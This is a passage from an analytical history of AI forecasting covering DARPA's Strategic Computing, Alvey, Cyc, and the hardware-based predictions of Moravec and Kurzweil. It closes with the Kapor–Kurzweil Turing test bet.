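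Some of the final evaluations were favourable. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software, and the "enormous gains" from parallel processing. Bibel and Shapiro both specialised in logic and computing, so they were likely to value these results more than most customers did. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few people wanted a special machine with unfamiliar software. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project strengthened Japanese computing, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

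### The US Strategic Computing programme

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software without specifying what the armed forces would get from them. He compared asking for results in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think he could persuade Congress to fund such an open-ended plan, and insisted on military applications and milestones.

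DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The plan estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million in its summary and about $500 million in a later chapter. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA spent $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

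The new computers would have "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning", according to the plan. Elsewhere DARPA was more modest, and expected the vehicle's sight and movement to be at least comparable to those of "lower animals". It gave no date for a machine with the full range of human abilities. It did give dates for particular skills:

| Skill | Target for 1986 | Final target |
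|---|---|---|
| Vision | Recognise crude objects in simple terrain | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings (1992) |
| Speech | Recognise 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | Recognise sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary, in moderate noise (1992) |
| Language | Accept simple commands and questions, for example to a database | Help several users plan, and understand streams of text (1993) |

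DARPA chose many of these numbers to suit the three applications, as Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out. The vehicle's schedule shows that a target may have little to do with anyone's honest estimate. Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, asked vision researchers what would be reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and, he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". When the researchers objected, Kelly settled for a schedule that he thought was too easy and they thought was too hard.

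### What the three applications delivered

The plan described a vehicle that could choose its own route and travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. The starting point was a university robot that needed fifteen minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. To move down the corridor at walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster. One passage of the plan put the computing power needed for the full vehicle at 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, and another put it at a trillion.

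In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at 3.5 km/h. By November 1987 it could average 14 km/h on the road and steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. A few months earlier it had become the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country by a route it chose itself. But its vision was unreliable. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and, in autumn, low sunlight glittering on polished pebbles all caused errors. A program that found the road on flat ground failed on hills, and the one written for hills failed on bends.

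DARPA dropped the vehicle's milestones after the November 1987 demonstration and cancelled the project the following April. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white, making it an easy target. Carnegie Mellon University continued work on its own vehicles, and by the mid-1990s one had reached 62 miles per hour on a highway.

DARPA also cancelled the pilot's assistant before it was finished, though parts of it proved useful. The naval system did much better, partly because the navy helped to design it and tested each version at its Pacific headquarters. By 1987 a program that tracked the readiness of ships could do in ninety minutes work that took the staff about fifteen hours.

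Roland and Shiman judge that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, mainly because of a failure to connect the parts. If a vehicle needs five new components, and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be ready is 17%. DARPA made connecting the parts harder by starting the applications at the same time as the underlying research. MIT received its contract for vision research in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration, so the engineers who had to meet the deadlines mostly used what they could buy.

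The programme was also short of money. Its planners requested $150 million for 1986, but it never received more than $132 million in any year. Some insiders blame the cuts for its failures. The cuts certainly slowed work on new computers, but the vehicle's worst problem was that nobody knew how to write a program that could reliably interpret its camera images.

DARPA was also wrong about which technologies would do best. Its plan called the advances in expert systems "perhaps the most stunning", but Roland and Shiman rank expert systems and vision as the greatest disappointments. They find that the work on speech and language met or exceeded its goals. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon program could recognise speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95% accuracy, a year before DARPA's deadline for a vocabulary of that size, although it ran at a tenth of the speed needed for live speech.

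### Britain's Alvey programme

Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey Programme, a five-year programme of joint research by companies and universities with a proposed budget of £350 million. It was named after John Alvey, the telecommunications executive who led the inquiry that proposed it. The inquiry wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused to pay more than half the cost of any industrial work, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 18 January 1984* (1984), and put the government's total share at around £200 million.

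Alvey's organisers avoided the term AI and called that part of the programme "intelligent knowledge-based systems". *To every thing there is a season* (Policy@Manchester, 2018), written by one of the programme's evaluators, describes the phrase as a deliberately coined synonym. The evaluators found mixed results overall but judged that the programme had largely met its technical objectives. A separate evaluation, summarised in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, credited the programme with reviving British AI after the lean years that followed the Lighthill report. The programme had made no promise of human-level AI for either evaluation to assess.

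### Expert systems and Cyc

Private companies were meanwhile buying expert systems for commercial reasons. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to work out the parts each customer's order needed. R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and saved an estimated $10 million a year. According to the same history, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

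These programs were useful only in situations their programmers had foreseen. DARPA's plan gives an example from ordinary software. A radar was supposed to track approaching aircraft, but four flew in together and then split up. The radar aimed at the middle of the group and lost them all, and programmers back home needed several days to correct the software. DARPA hoped that expert systems would be easier to correct, because people could change a rule without rewriting the program. But somebody still had to notice that a rule was missing, and large sets of rules became expensive to maintain.

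DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose expert systems that customers could fill with knowledge of any subject, but neither succeeded. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, later said that "there's no single universal mechanism for problem solving". The expert-systems boom ended in the late 1980s. Many firms abandoned their systems, and cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the specialized computers that programmers had used to write them.

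Douglas Lenat, who had written the program Eurisko, thought that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan. His team began typing in facts too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He expected that once Cyc contained enough of these facts, it could learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

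In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules, and he planned for about ten years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and other statements, nearly a hundred times as many, and people had written most of them by hand. Cyc had found some commercial uses, but it never became able to learn by reading instead of having people type in its knowledge. Language models have since acquired broad knowledge from text, as Lenat expected a machine could, but without the hand-written store of common sense he thought it would need first.

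### Whether the boom was about human-level AI

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful, narrow programs. He quotes Daniel Crevier, who remembered reading about expert systems as the next breakthrough while broad AI "might still be many years away". The press sometimes hinted at more than narrow programs. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough", but its author wrote that it would take many more years before the quality of computer thought rose "above the idiot level".

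DARPA went further than the companies did. It planned to develop "information fusion", among other abilities. In 1984 the same Fortune writer said that such a system, which would gather information from many sources, combine it and give advice, was a "promised fantasy", almost certainly "years and years away". But a machine that could do this for a naval commander would still have been far from doing the whole range of intellectual work. Roland and Shiman say the programme's machines would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", which is a stronger claim than the plan's dated targets support.

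Muehlhauser's view therefore fits the government programmes well. They show how accurately people predicted progress in speech, vision and computer hardware, but they should not be counted as failed predictions of human-level AI. Cyc is harder to classify, because Lenat wanted a machine with broad knowledge that could keep learning without help. That goal was much closer to human-level AI than anything the governments had scheduled, and he greatly underestimated the work it would require.

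## Moravec's forecasts from computer power

Hans Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computer power, whereas Lenat thought it lacked common sense and McCarthy thought it lacked ideas. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec was trying to get a robot cart to steer around obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, so he often had to wait hours to learn whether a change had helped. He decided the computers were about a million times too slow.

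A forecaster can do more with a shortage of power than with a shortage of ideas, because the price of computing has a long record. Moravec's argument rests on three premises:

1. We can express the useful work the brain does in instructions per second.
2. The price of computing falls at a steady rate, so we can estimate when a machine with the brain's power will be affordable.
3. AI gains new abilities soon after researchers get hardware powerful enough for them.

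This method is known as hardware extrapolation.

### The calculation from the retina

To compare brains with computers, Moravec needed a piece of nerve tissue whose job programmers had also written code for. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. The best-known version of the calculation is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which he wrote in 1997:

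- The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
- An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

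This is only a thousand instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He instead had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec then set the price of the "brain" at $1,000, because machines that think like people would make economic sense only if they cost less than people. Personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997 and had to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. He thought computers were then doubling in power every year, which gives 2017. The 1980s rate of one doubling every eighteen months gives 2027. He predicted that the machines would arrive in the 2020s.

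### Why his dates moved

Moravec had been making forecasts like this for twenty years, and the dates kept moving back.

| Written | Instructions per second to match the brain | What he expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | About 10<sup>12</sup> | Enough power for $1 million | Within about ten years |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer | About 2028 |
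| 1997 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Enough power for $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A robot with human intellectual abilities | By 2040 |

The earliest forecast comes from Moravec (1978), *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. The 1988 forecast comes from his book *Mind Children*, as he summarised it in the preface to *Robot* (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*).

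*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains why Moravec's forecasts changed. At first he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and later one the size of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he expected neither, so he asked when a powerful enough computer would be cheap enough for ordinary buyers. His estimate of the brain's computing power also grew. He first counted switching operations in the brain, then scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and finally by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

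In 1978 Moravec thought the price of computing power fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, raising his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold adds ten years to the forecast, and cutting the budget a thousandfold adds fifteen. These changes to his requirements therefore account for more than half of the delay.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the power needed for human-level AI by 2010, but the wiki entry *Hans Moravec* repeats a common claim that he predicted human-level AI itself by that date. He had written that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010" in an earlier paper, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), based on an analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300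 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected the next step in 2010. That forecast, which depended on three evenly spaced dates he had picked himself, failed.

### Waltz's version

David Waltz made a similar calculation in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988), but treated the hardware as perhaps the easiest part. He estimated that $20 million would buy one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. If computers became a thousand times faster every ten years, a machine at that price would match the brain's speed by 2012. Enough memory would take until 2017, and the software would probably take until well after that. The machine might then need twenty years of education, as a person does.

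Moravec's and Waltz's dates for a supercomputer with the brain's power are only a few years apart, but this agreement means little because they made different assumptions. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that the brain had the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Waltz assumed a much larger gap, a factor of four million, but got a similar date because he expected faster progress.

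Waltz was too optimistic about the hardware. If each calculation handles 64 binary digits, his figure for the brain comes to about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, reached that speed in 2022, ten years after his date. His forecast that human-level AI would take until well after 2017 was correct, but it would fit an arrival at any later date.

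### How much computing the brain does

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) calls the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The retina is thin, flat and highly specialised, and the rest of the brain may do more or less computing for its size than the retina does.

The researcher Anders Sandberg raised this problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), a set of comments on the 1997 calculation. Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate was too low. But scaling by neurons gives a lower figure, between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup> instructions a second. Sandberg also tried counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons, which gave 10<sup>16</sup>. Moravec replied that volume was a better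 guide than neuron count, because evolution could as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size.

Later estimates haven't settled how much computing power it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods and consulted more than thirty experts. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thinks 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second is more likely than not to be enough. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists much higher figures, from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, but they are for simulating a brain in detail. A machine could do the brain's work without copying its chemistry.

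These disagreements matter less than they seem to, because the price of computing falls so quickly. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the date by only five years. The range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> moves it by twenty years, a large but tolerable error in a forecast made forty years ahead.

### Whether prices kept falling

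The price trend was the least controversial part of the argument. When McCarthy reviewed *Mind Children* for its publisher, he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" (*Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, 1986). Chip engineers were more worried, and in 1996 major articles warned that progress might end within a decade. Moravec answered that engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, and that progress had then sped up.

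Moravec was right about the price. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money. It can do about 105 trillion calculations a second, just over 10<sup>14</sup>. A millionfold improvement in 28 years is one doubling about every seventeen months, slower than the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s, but he had allowed for a slowdown.

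The match is less exact than it looks, because the card needs a computer around it and reaches full speed only by doing thousands of similar calculations at once. It also has far too little memory by Moravec's standard. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and the card has about 32,000 megabytes. A few large hard disks could hold the rest, but reading data from them would be slow.

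### Whether ability follows the hardware

Moravec used the history of AI as evidence that its progress follows computer power. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers kept using machines of about 1 MIPS because the amount they spent on each machine fell as fast as prices did, from millions of dollars to a few thousand. He argued that AI had "marked time" during those thirty years. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and computers began to read print, recognise speech and drive on motorways.

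Moravec's thresholds for particular skills were rough. In 1997 he wrote that following a road took 100 MIPS, and gave Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles as the example. But according to his *Rise of the Robots*, the Navlab that drove itself across most of the United States in 1995 used a 25-MIPS laptop.

McCarthy had objected to the whole idea in 1976, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also noted that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one if people are willing to wait. By Moravec's own figures, a computer of the time would need 160,000 seconds, about two days, to analyse one picture as thoroughly as a person. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate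 the result if power was all he lacked.

This is a strong objection, because nobody could write the program. Moravec's essay suggests an answer. Researchers find good programs by trying many bad ones, and they can't try many when a computer takes two days to process each picture. Later events mostly support him. In 1988, Waltz described neural networks that learned from examples, including one that had learned to pronounce English words, but he thought such methods would suit only parts of an intelligent system. Researchers later built image recognition and language models on the same basic method, with far more computing power and data and some important new ideas.

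In the 1998 commentary, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer power was the main limit there. These researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson argued that progress on those might not follow computer power at all. He also asked whether, on Moravec's view, we should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

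Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck, and therefore on "having enough lottery tickets". This is a large concession, because it means a forecast also needs an estimate of how much trial and error remains.

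Supercomputers show how large that remainder can be. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and exceeded 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the figure *Mind Children* had given for the brain. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005. No human-level AI followed for at least twenty years. Moravec had expected owners to keep such machines for scientific work, so he didn't think their arrival would be enough. But if the right program had been easy to write, someone would probably have paid for a machine to run it.

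### Running a system and training it

Part of the delay came from training, which takes far more computation than running a trained AI system. Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second is the power needed to run a mind that has already been trained. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed a Turing test, does about 800 billion calculations for each word or piece of a word, so a machine with Moravec's power and enough memory could produce over a hundred a second. But Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train the model, which would take that machine 12,000 years.

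Moravec recognized that training would need more computing power than running the robots. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into every robot. A supercomputer that powerful would still need twelve years to train LLaMa-3.1-405B.

Moravec was less perceptive about who would pay. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But as his own point about copying implies, a company can spend far more than $20 million on training one model because it can then sell the model's work to millions of customers.

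People still disagree about what this history shows. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie draws on Moravec's essays for a theory of that name. By contrast, a participant in the discussion of *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* argues that a thousand graphics processors could already run a thousand brain-sized minds, and that we lack only the algorithms. McCarthy believed something similar in 1976. Ability did rise with computing power over the decades, which was Moravec's main prediction, but no one could tell from computing power alone when a particular ability would appear.

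### Moravec's paradox

*Mind Children* also contains Moravec's best-known observation, now called Moravec's paradox. In a passage reprinted in You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox*, he wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

Moravec used evolution to explain why computers did arithmetic well but saw and moved badly compared with people. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, because the animals that did these things badly died. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it inefficiently. In long arithmetic, billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. Moravec imagined rewiring them into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, which would make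 the brain a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer. Early computers seemed powerful because people compared them with human arithmetic, but they seemed feeble when people attached cameras and tried to make them see.

The paradox fits some of what has happened since. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that moving the pieces is still harder for a chess-playing robot than choosing the moves. The paradox fits perception badly, because by the mid-2010s neural networks were recognising objects in photographs about as well as people on a standard test, long before AI proved a major theorem. Moravec also pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with theorem proving in the foothills. He put social interaction on the peaks beside hand–eye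 coordination, but chatbots can now pass for people in short conversations, while robots' hands are still clumsy.

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the AI as Normal Technology essay, says nobody has ever checked whether Moravec's paradox is true. He thinks it reflects the values of people who build AI more than the facts (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). He has a point, because people remember the surprising cases. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but nobody cites either as a paradox. The contrast between reasoning and handling objects is real, but it is a poor guide to which skill machines will learn next.

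### The robots he expected

Moravec predicted when future robots would arrive by comparing them with animal brains. He expected that by 2010, robots as big as people, with 5,000 MIPS of computing power and minds like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robots comparable to mice, monkeys and finally people would follow at intervals of about ten years, the last by 2040. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 reprint of his article, still gave 2010 for the lizard-like robots. In a later talk, *Robots*, Moravec moved that date to 2020.

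His forecast for a simpler machine was fairly accurate. In 1998 he expected small vacuuming robots in homes by 2005, and iRobot released the Roomba in 2002, though early models cleaned without making a map. The lizard-like household robot did not arrive by either of the dates he gave. Lack of computer power can't be the reason, since ordinary personal computers had passed 5,000 MIPS before 2010.

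Moravec said he would be proved wrong about hardware if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, which would mean brains have some ability that computers lack. Housework now looks like a candidate, but a shortage of training data is a more ordinary explanation. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. Robots may need that experience more than a new principle, and they have until 2040 to get it on Moravec's timetable.

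## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose products include a reading machine for the blind, predicted human-level AI from the falling price of computing, as Moravec did. He also had a theory of why the price falls, which implied that it would fall faster and faster. He started collecting data on technology around 1980, because he thought most inventions failed by reaching the market too early or too late.

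### The law and its curve

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Faster computers help them design even faster ones, so the amount of computing a dollar buys grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them, which shortens the time between doublings.

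Kurzweil's law concerns how much computing a dollar buys, whatever the technology. Moore's law is narrower: Intel's Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as another took over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next, so his forecast did not depend on Moore's law continuing, as one based on chips would.

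The mathematics is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing per dollar is proportional to it. Let *N* be the money people spend on computing. With the constants combined into one, *k*, knowledge grows like this:

d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*

If spending stays the same, the solution is an ordinary exponential. If spending grows exponentially, as *e<sup>gt</sup>*, the solution is a double exponential, with *W* proportional to exp((*k*/*g*)*e<sup>gt</sup>*).

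Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to his historical data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

*S* = 10<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

For 2023, the fraction is 1.23, and 3.4 raised to that power is about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 gives 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. This equals Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the human brain's power, which was a hundred times Moravec's.

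| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10<sup>16</sup> (one human brain) | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10<sup>26</sup> (ten billion human brains) | 8 months |

The shrinking doubling time matters most in the long run. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2026 instead of 2023, but ten billion brains' worth only in about 2066. Kurzweil sometimes blurred the difference between growth with a fixed doubling time and growth with a shrinking one. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology doubled in power every year and would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years, but 25 doublings give a factor of only 34 million.

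### Whether computing kept to the curve

The graphics card that matched Moravec's estimate in January 2025 does about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> for that date, nearly 500 times as many. The curve passes 10<sup>14</sup> in 2016, which by this measure is eight years early.

Kurzweil could object that his 2001 projections assumed the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper. Nvidia advertises about 3,350 trillion lowest-precision calculations a second for the same card. By that measure, his curve was about fifteen times too high, or three and a half years early, which is quite good for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead.

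Kurzweil's prediction that the growth rate would rise was less accurate. Based on the comparison with Moravec's figures, the price of computing halved about every seventeen months between 1997 and 2025, while Kurzweil's curve required the halving time to fall from fifteen months to eleven. Computing kept getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, as he predicted, but the decline in price didn't speed up as his law required.

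The software engineer Dan Luu thinks Kurzweil should have foreseen this. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu writes that chip engineers around 2000 generally expected the recent speedup to be temporary, and that lecturers were already telling undergraduates so. He also accuses Kurzweil of choosing data points that bend the curve upwards, including one very old machine. That complaint is weaker against the graph of 49 machines, which covers the whole century, though "famous" is a loose criterion for including a machine.

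The choice of examples is a bigger problem when Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing. He argued that the first cells took billions of years to evolve, humanlike species took millions, and the first technologies took tens of thousands, whereas important innovations now take a few years. But people know far more about recent events and divide them more finely. A historian may count the web and the smartphone as separate revolutions and the whole development of stone tools as one. In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of major events, most of them compiled by other people, which showed the same acceleration. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because the compilers were all looking back from about the same date.

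This kind of progress also has no unit. Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, because the rate was doubling every decade. He seems to have counted each decade at its final rate. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, but nobody could check either figure. By 2010 he had narrowed his claim about technology, saying that the law did not apply outside information technology.

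### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil is known for two dates that people often confuse. He expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, which he regards as proof of human-level intelligence. He also expects that by 2045 people will have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold, which he calls the singularity. The first prediction could be right even if the second is badly wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him on both.

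Kurzweil was less definite in 1990. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he expected newspapers to report the first passes between 2000 and 2010, in tests with naive judges and too little time, and experts to dispute them for decades. He put the undisputed pass "sometime between 2020 and 2070". His description of the disputes was very accurate. The reports came a little late, with Eugene Goostman in 2014, and Kurzweil was among those who dismissed that result, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

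*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and 2029 became Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. The 2001 essay dealt mainly with hardware and predicted that a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power in about 2023. Asked in 2013 when anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029" (O'Keefe 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). He had done so since 1999, but in 1990 he gave a fifty-year range. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 date, which is now three years away.

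Kurzweil has changed the predicted event more than the date. At different times he has given 2029 as the date for an artificial brain, a passed Turing test, and an AI that can do "everything that any human being can do". These are different predictions, since a machine might well pass a Turing test based on a long text conversation by 2029 and still be unable to do physical work such as fixing a boiler.

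The date 2045 comes from *The Singularity Is Near*. People already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing in 2005, enough to buy a billion $1,000 computers. Once a $1,000 computer matches all human brains combined, a year's spending buys a billion times humanity's brainpower. But the book's own curve doesn't reach that point until 2049, and in 2045 a trillion dollars buys only about 24 million times humanity's brainpower.

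Nothing special happens to the curve in either year. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil accepted that growth stays finite and that there is no mathematical break. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea in "The Singularity Is Always Near", and Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can hardly see. The date is therefore partly a matter of choice. Someone who thought a millionfold increase was enough to make the future unrecognisable would read an earlier date off the same curve.

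### From cheap computing to intelligence

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence and expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. Scientists would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region does, and write programs that do the same. The machine would then educate itself by reading. He argued that the law covered this work too, because scanners and computer models of neurons were improving exponentially.

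Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged this step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch (AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*). They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, since science would have to speed up enormously. They expected it to slow down instead because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". For example, a better scanner might reveal ten new kinds of variation for every one it helps to explain.

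In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. One of those arguments, which he had also used in 2002, concerns the genome. He estimated that the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a fairly simple design that organises itself as a child learns. He thought scientists would need to understand only the design, and could do so without tracing every connection.

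This is a reasonable answer to the idea that the brain is too complicated to describe, but it doesn't show how long the work will take. A short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher, and a genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, relying heavily on the cell's chemistry.

AI researchers mostly avoided the problem by building language models without a detailed understanding of the brain, an approach closest to Allen and Greaves's third route. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but progress in AI did not have to wait for it. Kurzweil was wrong about the main source of the software but more perceptive about the rest. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own "by the second decade of the twenty-first century", and language models began to do something like this at the end of that decade.

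### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The rules, in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), are much stricter than those of any test described so far. Three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent a life history. The computer has to meet two conditions:

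- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is hard to meet because the computer has to seem at least as human as most of the real people, and even a perfect imitation would sometimes fail by chance. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, would have to decide.

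Kapor's strongest argument, in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), was that people learn mostly by experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine which had only read books would give itself away if a judge asked about things nobody writes down. He thought a computer might get a perfect score on a university entrance test or win a television quiz, because those depend on retained facts. He also doubted that the brain is a kind of computer.

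In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed with Kapor that most experience is not book learning, and called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people. He also agreed that emotion is at the heart of the problem, but saw no reason engineers couldn't copy the parts of the brain that handle it.

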